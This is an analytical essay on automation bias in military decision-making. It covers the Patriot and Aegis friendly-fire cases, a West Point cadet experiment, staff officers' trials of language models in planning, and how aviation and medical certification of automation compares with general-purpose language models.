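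Whether "automation bias" describes the Tornado case is debatable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites both Patriot shootdowns as examples, but reserves the term for operators who had contrary evidence available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did make a check, and what it could learn in a minute agreed with the software. The crew had no reason to doubt the classification, though practice with false alarms might have given it one. The F/A-18 shootdown is a better example if the Army board was right that contrary evidence was available.

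### What the Army changed

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The crews launched no more missiles in that war. In 2017, Hawley reported that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot launch.

The Army then replaced the improvised standby procedure with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement, so an order to bring launchers to ready could no longer lead to an engagement without their consent. The design changes created more new training than Hawley's team had expected because each one altered the procedures that crews had to learn.

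Instructors also added scenarios resembling the 2003 incidents, a form of failure exposure, and taught operators how to query the system for evidence for and against its classification. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

Hawley's laboratory and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration course for soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Expert operators taught the course using deliberate practice, in which trainees work on cases hard enough to stretch their skills. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures. Afterwards, units could obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered more important.

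In 2017 Hawley still found serious gaps. Training was not much longer than before the war. Operators need several years to become competent, but the Army usually moved them to other jobs before then. During tests of new Patriot software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when testers departed from the script. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which people who had practised with one kind of failure were no better prepared for another.

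Hawley gives no error counts from before and after the reforms, and the Army may have improved its training since 2017. The earlier part of this account has outside support from J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who concluded from a Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Patriot's friendly-fire record after 2003 can't show whether the retraining worked, because the Air Force's control over launches removed most chances to repeat the mistake.

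### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems function by function.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | By hand, or with separate automatic rules for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks | By hand, or with a single automatic identification mode |
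| Firing with human approval | Software picks out threats and the crew engages them | Same |
| Firing without human approval | Software fires at targets that meet set criteria unless the crew stops it | Same |

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy used similar technology very differently. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do the work by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible towards a contact that did not reply. It also described training as never-ending. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's policies favoured the system's decisions and the Navy's favoured human ones. They mention certification as another way organisations can shape reliance on automation, but give little detail on how the Navy certifies its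 crews.

The manual is weaker evidence for this contrast than it first appears. It also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did much the same. The manual was published three years after the Navy's worst Aegis error, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster, and it can't show how the crew responsible had trained.

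The Vincennes made that error in July 1988, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and fired.

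Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias against the automation, but it differs from ordinary algorithm aversion because they do not suggest that the crew considered the correct data and rejected it. The crew seems not to have taken the data in, much as some Berlin students opened the right reading but remembered the value they expected. A crew that expects an attack may misread a display whether or not it trusts the machine. Giving people a larger part in the decision protects against software errors but leaves more room for human error.

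### Whether training explains the difference

The inference that Navy training prevents over-reliance became harder to defend in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the carrier's group hours earlier, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another anti-ship missile. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second jet and missed by one or two aircraft lengths.

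Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, were working properly, though both had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was down. The case closely resembles the Tornado shootdown, but the Gettysburg's commander had better information than the Patriot crew did. The investigators judged the decision to fire wrong "when measured against the totality of information available".

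The Gettysburg case still supports the view that training matters. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the shootdown on a lack of joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, the kind of failure that crew resource management addresses. But the shootdown also counts against the idea that a service can protect itself simply by favouring human decisions.

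Other differences between the services, such as the threat each faced, could also explain the contrast. In 2003, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. With the same error rate and 900 incoming missiles, fewer than one warning in 200 would be wrong. The Defense Science Board made a similar point when it said Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks. Training crews to trust the software would have been much safer under those conditions.

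Design is another possible explanation. Aegis crews can switch on the automatic identification rules separately, whereas Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode leaves operators so little control. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. It also covers the destroyer USS John McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which the Navy initially blamed on the crew before later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Software contributed to the Gettysburg error too. The War Zone quotes a Navy officer saying that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

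The number of engagements also complicates the comparison. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2% to 52%. Kahn and colleagues give no equivalent count for Aegis. A service that rarely fires will shoot down few friendly aircraft regardless of its training, and the Gettysburg incident happened during an unusually intense naval campaign.

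Training probably contributed to the Tornado's loss, because the crew had learned to engage early and a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. This evidence comes from reconstructing the shootdown. Comparing the Army with the Navy adds little, since the services differed in too many other ways. A fairer test would put Patriot crews with different training through the same simulated raids, including friendly aircraft with dead transponders, and count both the friendly aircraft they shot down and the real missiles they let through.

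### Lethal stakes and a bounded system

Instructors taught Patriot crews to trust the machine, and commanders and official guidance reinforced this, whereas the instructors in the Illinois and Berlin experiments wanted people to check it. An organisation can therefore create automation bias through its own training, and a warning lecture would do little while drills, duty rotas and default settings all favour speed. Airlines also had to correct training that left pilots with false beliefs about their automation, but Patriot doctrine made trust the normal response.

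A Patriot crew that waits in order to check the system may die, a risk that civilian studies rarely include. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram again, for example, loses a minute. Making crews too reluctant to fire would also have been dangerous, since they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The lethal stakes alone did not make crews careful enough, perhaps because the danger of being hit was more vivid to them than the danger of hitting a friendly aircraft.

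The Army could turn the 2003 errors into practice scenarios because Patriot's automation has a fixed function and a few modes, and because investigators could establish how it had failed.

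## Tests on military users: West Point cadets and staff officers

Investigators had to reconstruct what the Patriot crews saw and believed, whereas researchers in an experiment can record each decision as people make it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues report an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They say it provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

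### Friend or enemy

In May 2025, 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course were invited to take part, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They used the taper of each aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether the aircraft on the screen was friendly or hostile. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit. In each of the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. The last five rounds were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

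After most answers, the cadet saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep or change the answer. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Recommendations were randomly right or wrong, so about half were wrong regardless of how the adviser was described.

The comparison group came from a 2022 survey that gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had already reported on that survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

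| | Cadets (2025) | Public (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

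### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues excluded the hard rounds from these error rates because respondents could not always check the advice when a feature was completely hidden. That left 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each should have received it in about 524 rounds. The 516 rounds must therefore include nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

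The adjusted figures are about twice as high as the raw ones because they count only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9% of all 516 rounds but 7.8% of the roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice. The same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. The published estimates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, also adjust for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. They are the better measure of how easily wrong advice misled each group. The true rate probably lies between 4.4% and 12.1% for cadets and between 15.0% and 21.3% for the public.

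The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as averse to good algorithmic advice as the public, and that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But if about 258 of the cadets' rounds came with right advice, the 229 recorded rejections are 89% of them. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of these rounds, although they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. In most of the 229 rounds, the cadet's first answer was probably right and the AI agreed with it, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. We can therefore learn little about algorithm aversion in either group from the near-identical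 44.4% and 45.1%.

### Whether education explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and the cadets scored higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI (0.41 out of 1, against 0.25). They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs. Paying attention to whether a system has been tested is a sensible habit, but it did not help here because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often.

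The study's regression suggests that exposure to AI does not explain the cadets' lower error rate. Respondents with a stronger background in AI did not follow wrong advice less often, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjustment for AI background. But the index of AI background may be too crude to capture what cadets learn, since it relies on two quiz questions and self-reports.

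Skill at the task is a plausible alternative explanation. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%, so the public's 52% in practice suggests that many of them could not tell the aircraft apart. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and following it is hardly automation bias if the person cannot interpret the evidence against it. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill poorly, because a person guessing at random would get four or five right almost one time in five.

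The cadets were also less willing to change their answers in general, including after advice from a human analyst. When half of the advice is wrong, ignoring all of it is a good strategy for anyone with some skill at the task, and a cadet who never changed an answer would have shown no automation bias. The same reluctance would do harm in a headquarters where the software is right 95% of the time. Reluctance can't fully explain the cadets' results, because they responded to how well tested the adviser was.

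The two groups also differed in that West Point selects its students, 72% of the participating cadets were men compared with 43% of the public sample, and the public came from nine countries. The cadets took the survey three years after the public, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter because the task needs no technical knowledge and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But attitudes may have changed even if understanding has not, since three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes may have made young people everywhere more cautious. The cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing. Some of that difference may be due to when the groups were surveyed rather than to the cadets being at West Point.

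A fairer test would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course this term or next term, and give both groups the same task between the two courses. Each cadet would need more rounds, because the 2025 design gave each one only about one easy round with wrong AI advice. The test should also measure omission errors, which the 2025 experiment could not do because respondents who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers.

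The aid also differed from the software that staff officers use, because it gave a one-word verdict on a picture. That is closer to what the Patriot crews faced than to planning with a language model. The experiment does not show how cadets would handle a page of fluent reasoning like the ChatGPT advice that misled trained doctors in Lahore.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study suggests that a short introduction to AI might worsen automation bias. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to strike a better balance. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The results seemed to fit this prediction. After AI advice, an estimated 20% of people with the weakest background in AI changed their answers,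 compared with 25% in the middle of the range and 16% at the top.

Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer after AI advice, including changes from wrong to right, so their curve shows how willing people were to rely on AI, not how often it misled them. The drop at the top of the curve is also uncertain. The 16% appears to be the value for a perfect score on the index, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in their summary table, the published coefficients imply about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background.

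It is also unclear where the cadets would fall on the curve. Kahn and colleagues argue that they are further along it, towards good calibration. The average rates of changing answers support this, since they peak at an index of about 0.2, well below the cadets' average. But in the regression that also accounts for age, education and other factors, the peak is at about 0.42, almost exactly where the cadets are, even after allowing for a small change in how the researchers weighted the index. If the regression is right, the cadets should have been among the people most inclined to follow AI, but they relied on it less than the public did.

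Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence of calibration in their results for people who had done badly during practice. When those with little background in AI changed an answer, they corrected a mistake only about half the time and otherwise replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those with the most background corrected a mistake nearly 70% of the time. But nobody assigned these people to learn about AI, and those who had learned about it may already have been better at weighing advice. An academy could test officers before and after an introductory course to see whether it makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

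Surveys of how far military personnel trust AI may not predict their behaviour. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and supervise it. The cadets' average trust in AI was almost the same as the public's (0.61 against 0.59), but wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often. Respondents who trusted AI more did not make significantly more errors. The Berlin students' trust ratings were also a poor guide to how carefully they checked.

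### Officers planning with language models

No published trial appears to have measured how often officers who plan with a language model accept its wrong output. Staff colleges and the armed services ran several trials in 2025 and 2026, but mostly reported speed, volume of work and the quality of the final plan.

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by instructors and students from the college, gives the fullest account. In a war game held there in November 2025, officers entered their moves in a spreadsheet and a language model judged the results. The model had access to the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities. The officers overruled it repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the size of missile salvos, corrected optimistic estimates of losses, and stopped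 it from moving supply units without orders.

These corrections show that the officers did not accept everything, but there is no count of the errors they missed. The model's report on each turn was 800 to 1,200 words long, and the officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate it. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes, so unless they had studied the report beforehand, they could only have checked the parts that looked wrong. Once, the model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base before the students responsible for supply noticed it. That was useful, but it is unclear whether anybody would have noticed the shortage if the model had missed it.

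The article recommends making AI war games the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year and teaching every mid-career officer to validate and override a model's output. The college could measure that skill with the same exercise. Instructors would plant known errors in some of the model's reports, then count how many errors each group caught and how many sound results it overruled.

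Other trials have used language models in earlier stages of planning. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment in which a conventional staff of 14 students worked alongside a team of two students with several AI agents. If two officers can produce as much as 14, the staff could be much smaller, but it would also have 12 fewer people who might notice a mistake. According to War on the Rocks, students at the Marine Corps' staff college were more likely to use a language model during mission analysis than in later steps. Errors in mission analysis can be especially harmful because every course of action depends on the staff's first understanding of the problem.

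Officers who used AI in a command post during a training rotation propose in a Modern War Institute article that commanders keep the conceptual work, such as framing the problem and accepting risk. AI would help the staff with supporting work, such as comparing options and turning guidance into orders. This division of work is sensible, but it does not remove automation bias, because commanders frame the problem using what the staff gives them.

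### Faster plans and better plans

The US Air Force has gone further in measuring the quality of AI plans. Its DASH experiments test planning tools, not all of them necessarily language models, with operators who direct air battles. In the second experiment, according to Breaking Defense (2025), the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. In the third, 97% of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48% of those that people made without them, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article. Henley gives no figure for the other tools.

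Results like these make it harder to say what a human reviewer should contribute. If an officer reviews 100 such plans, catches one of the three bad ones and mistakenly rejects ten sound ones, 87 of the remaining 89 are viable. That is about 98%, up from 97% before the review. The review could still be worthwhile if the bad plan would have led to deaths and the rejected ones were easy to replace. To judge that, the Air Force would need to know which plans operators accepted and rejected, but Henley reports only that their trust in the tools rose during the experiment. One initially sceptical participant came to regard some outputs as 80% solutions that gave operators a good starting point. Rising trust is welcome if the tools are reliable, but it could also mean that operators were checking less.

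A more recent DASH experiment measured in greater detail how the work was done. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that gave operators and developers immediate measurements of each trial, and government-owned software into which companies can plug competing tools. The results cover cognitive workload and the speed of the process, but not whether operators accepted wrong plans. The set-up would suit such a test, because the organisers could show operators an unworkable plan on the same screen as sound ones and record how they responded.

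The Army War College has come closest to documenting the bias itself, though only through anecdotes. The team that deferred to Donovan's flawed plan in July 2025 had started without AI because the organisers discouraged its use at first. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, and took 30 minutes of play to notice the flaw. Wilcox and Metcalf interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the first proposal the team saw shaped its later thinking.

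They also describe an exercise two weeks earlier, in which Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. This looks like an omission error, but the students may have missed Taiwan even without the model. The lead facilitator had seen students leave it out in earlier runs, and attributed this to the island dropping out of the news. To show that the model caused the omission, the college would have to run the exercise with and without it.

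Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners "break models in training" before using them in operations, which is a form of failure exposure. They also want officers to stop and work without the software whenever they begin to lose their grasp of the plan. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that the programme that paid for Donovan had no money for further development, so the company did not fix the faults that the war games exposed. Trainers could still have taught officers about those faults, but there is no sign that anyone tested whether such teaching helped.

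Research on other military uses of AI may be moving faster. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, studies human judgement with a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. Choosing targets is a narrower task than planning, so such research cannot establish how officers treat a language model's plan.

### Leaders who never see the model

Political leaders deciding whether to use force may never open a decision-support system. They receive intelligence assessments from analysts who may have used one, and by then several people have restated the system's output in their own words. None of the experiments on military users tested such leaders, and training them is difficult because they have little time and move on after a few years. The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy distinguishes between people who lead AI work and people who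 only use the tools, which at least reflects the fact that a minister and an analyst need different lessons. An analyst needs practice at spotting bad outputs, while a minister mainly needs to know which parts of an assessment came from a machine, how its accuracy was tested, and who has tried to disprove it.

Governments can also build that last step into their procedures. After the Iraq Inquiry criticised the flawed intelligence behind Britain's case for war in 2003, the Ministry of Defence issued *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that invites everyone involved to question a plan. It recommends war games to test assumptions and red teams to argue against the prevailing view. The ministry set up an office for this kind of challenge in 2022. Such offices could examine AI-generated assessments in the same way if analysts record where they used a model. A red team also needs enough independence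 to disagree and enough access to senior officials to be heard.

British officials designed these measures to counter groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on a shared view without testing it. Their effect on automation bias is unknown, and they take time that a leader in a crisis may not have. Training does not replace them, because people who have taken a course may become overconfident in their ability to spot a machine's mistakes.

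Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, is more optimistic about armed forces. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard in itself, but that militaries can shape how people use machines through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, to a degree that few civilian organisations can. Her example is Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are at that moment. They still monitor the launch closely. The rule works because the Navy knows when the computer is better. The same control over training can do harm, as it did with the Patriot crews.

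The cadets' low error rate depended on a task with only two possible answers and a picture that let anyone with enough skill check the advice.

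## Certified automation and general-purpose language models compared

The Berlin researchers could make their diagnostic aid miss an alarm at will, and Army instructors could rebuild the 2003 shootdowns as practice scenarios. Both groups worked with bounded automation, meaning a system with a fixed function, known operating limits and documented failures. Aviation and medical regulators require much of this before an airline or a hospital can use a system, so instructors in those fields start with a description of what they have to teach. A general-purpose language model comes with hardly any such description, which is a bigger problem for some kinds of training than for others.

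### How an aircraft system gains approval

A manufacturer first states what a system does and the conditions in which it must work. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on the main American safety rule for aircraft systems, these conditions include the aircraft's whole normal operating range, its emergency procedures, and weather such as turbulence and lightning. The manufacturer then identifies the ways the system could fail, works out how each failure would affect the aircraft and its crew, and shows that the worst failures are the rarest.

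| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Allowed frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or more work | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

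Test flights could never establish that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% sure, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without that failure, which is a year's flying for a million airliners. Engineers therefore estimate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. The FAA does not normally accept such a calculation on its own, and expects manufacturers to look for a common cause that could disable both sensors.

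The manufacturer's analysis must also consider which alerts pilots will see, what they should do, whether they can detect the fault, and what mistakes they might reasonably make. The 2024 revision puts more emphasis on documenting failures and pilots' response times, as instructed by a law Congress passed in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals to push the nose down. Approval therefore doesn't guarantee that the documents describe everything a pilot needs to learn.

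A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and lets trained pilots intervene. The rule dates from May 2013, long after the Boeing 777 entered service and two months before the Asiana crash. The 777's autothrottle behaved consistently in HOLD mode, but the crew's confusion suggests that its behaviour was ambiguous.

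The FAA exempts equipment such as emergency lighting from its probability limits because evacuations vary so much that it has been unable to define scenarios for judging that equipment. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. This approach may be a better precedent for language models than the table above, since nobody can list all the situations in which officers will use one.

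### Training for one type of aircraft

To command a large aircraft or a jet, a pilot must hold a type rating, a qualification for that particular type. A board of FAA specialists evaluates each new or modified aircraft and recommends what its pilots should learn. FAA guidance from September 2025 describes how the board compares a modified aircraft with an earlier one, records the differences in tables, and assigns training and checks at one of five levels of rigour. Airline pilots training on a variant must repeat the full initial course unless the FAA finds parts of it unnecessary.

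Car drivers get nothing comparable. In a study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe driver-assistance software that changes overnight in an update that comes with written notes but no exam. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because its steering assistance did too little to prevent misuse, and the remedy was another update, with more alerts and an optional text summary. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Officers who use the newest commercial model at home and an older one at headquarters could make the same mistake.

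Staff officers' use of language models currently looks much more like driving than flying. If the Pentagon required a two-hour refresher for each new model version, the length of the Command and General Staff College's course, the roughly 500,000 people who use its portal nearly every day would spend about a million working hours on each version. An aviation-style rule would therefore be practical only if versions changed seldom or if it covered far fewer people.

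### Approving software that learns

Machine learning is hard to fit into this certification system because engineers do not write the software's logic, which is learned from data. Regulators have responded by controlling what they can, mainly the software's purpose, data and version.

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software seeks FDA approval for a stated use, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers later changes to the software. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The FDA also wants the method for developing, validating and introducing each change, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The guidance is not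 binding. The FDA does not license doctors to use individual products, so medicine controls the device more tightly than the training of the person using it.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has gone furthest in adapting aircraft approval to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper covers only models that are "frozen" at approval and do not keep learning in service. The applicant must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and say what training and skills its users should have. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in the two most critical classes of aircraft function, so the first candidates for approval are modest. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* lists software that warns of a runway overrun, followed by software that detects other aircraft.

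Language models are still marginal to this work. EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, cover systems that learn from fixed sets of data and leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA announced a further draft of its concept paper, with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI among the additions (EASA, 2026). A paper EASA wrote for a September conference still listed language models among the emerging technologies for experts to discuss (EASA, 2026). None of these regulators oversees the planning software used in military headquarters, so armed forces would have to set equivalent requirements themselves.

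### A language model on the same points

| | Certified aircraft system or medical device | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Fixed before approval | Whatever the user asks for |
| Response to the same request | Consistent | Can vary in wording and substance |
| Failures | Manufacturer identifies them and their effects | Some known patterns, no complete list |
| Changes | Assessed before use, with new training where needed | New versions arrive often, usually without retraining |
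| Error rate | Measured for the stated use | Differs from one question to the next |

Answers vary partly because a model writes a few characters at a time, usually choosing among likely continuations with some randomness. An organisation can reduce the randomness, but the answer still depends on the rest of the conversation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses matched the doctor's far more often when the doctor had answered first. An instructor who demonstrates a model's mistake one day may see it answer the same question correctly the next day, or when a trainee words the question differently.

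Error rates are just as hard to establish. GPT-4o outscored the Lahore doctors on average but not on every case, and more careful prompting lowered the error rate in the experiment with invented clinical details. A headquarters that knows its model is "90% accurate" therefore knows little about how reliable it is on a particular question, because the figure depends on the mix of questions and on who wrote the prompts.

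Accuracy can also drop sharply when circumstances change. Probasco and colleagues note that models predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A war against an unfamiliar enemy would be a similar change. Certified systems face this problem too, as happened with Patriot's classification criteria in Iraq, but their operators can at least compare the new conditions with a written list of the old ones.

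A list of a language model's errors goes out of date with new versions. The Lahore group switched from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5.1 between trials, and a lesson about the first model's typical mistakes might have misled doctors about the second. Newer models are usually better, so trainers also have fewer errors to draw on for a new list.

### What a language model offers that certified systems do not

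A fixed function is also a limitation. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that suffered an engine failure in 2010. Debris damaged many other systems, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with the many alerts. The alerting system followed its certified logic, which could not take account of the wider situation, and often prompted the crew to repeat the same actions even as a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The pilots eventually set the list of alerts aside, worked out what was still functioning, and landed safely.

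A language model can accept an unforeseen combination of facts in plain words and suggest what to deal with first. Headquarters want these models because much staff work involves such problems. Commanders already use tactical and operational models, but Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few of these, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A good language model may well make fewer mistakes than an unvalidated campaign model or a tired planner.

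An officer can also ask a language model for its assumptions, reasons or level of confidence, while Patriot operators could not question their system in such an open-ended way. Confidence ratings may help, as the Lahore group's traffic light suggested.

The benefit of a warning depends on which errors it catches. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and flags 100 as doubtful, including 35 of the wrong ones. Officers who check only the flagged answers can catch 35 errors by checking a tenth of the answers. Of the 900 unflagged answers, 15 are wrong, an error rate of 1.7% compared with 5% for the full set. Users may take the missing flag as a sign that an answer is sound, as the Berlin students did when their aid raised no alarm.

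Explanations are riskier than flags. A model's stated reasons are also generated text and may not describe how it reached its answer, whereas a manual describes how an autothrottle works. Supporting citations made physicians more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Asking for reasons is therefore useful when the officer can check them, for example when the model bases its recommendation on a bridge's weight limit. A fluent account of why the northern route suits the commander's intent may only make the recommendation harder to doubt.

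### What each kind of training needs

| Training method | What trainers need | With certified automation | With a general-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining automation bias | Nothing specific to the system | Possible | Possible |
| Failure exposure | Known types of failure that they can stage | The manufacturer's analysis supplies many | Only types that somebody has already found |
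| Teaching the system's logic | Stable rules that somebody can state | Possible, including the exceptions | Mostly facts about the set-up, such as which documents the model can search |
| Training for a new version | A record of what has changed | Part of a pilot's qualification | Only if the organisation tests each version itself |

A lecture on automation bias transfers easily from certified automation to general-purpose language models because it describes people rather than a particular machine. But lectures were the least effective method for professional pilots. Exposing trainees to automation failures produced better results in Berlin, although that method depends on what the instructors know about the machine.

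In one respect, a language model is easier to use for failure exposure than a cockpit system. The instructor can edit the model's output instead of having to make the model fail, as the Lahore researchers did with ChatGPT's advice. A staff instructor could change a movement time or delete a minefield from a summary and give it to a trainee as the model's work. The exercise is less realistic if trainees can question the model, since a follow-up question may produce the correct figure and reveal the edit. Hand-made errors may also be easier to spot than the model's own, unless instructors copy them from real cases.

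Teaching officers a system's logic is harder with a language model than with certified automation. EASA warns that it may be difficult to describe the behaviour of learned systems fully through requirements. A course that presented a model's general tendencies as firm rules could leave officers as wrongly confident as the Asiana pilot was.

### The chance of meeting a rare failure

Letting officers use the model until they have seen it fail is a reasonable way to prepare them for common failures, but they are unlikely to see rare ones without using it a very large number of times.

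If a type of failure occurs at random in 1% of uses, and each trainee uses the model 50 times during a course, the chance that a trainee never encounters the failure is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. Only about 40% of trainees will encounter it.

| The failure occurs in | Trainees who meet it in 50 uses | Uses needed for 95% of trainees to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of uses | 99% | 29 |
| 5% of uses | 92% | 59 |
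| 1% of uses | 40% | 299 |
| 0.1% of uses | 5% | 2,995 |

Trainees can encounter a failure without noticing it, so the Berlin researchers told their students how well they had done. If trainees spot only one error in three, the 40% falls to about 15%.

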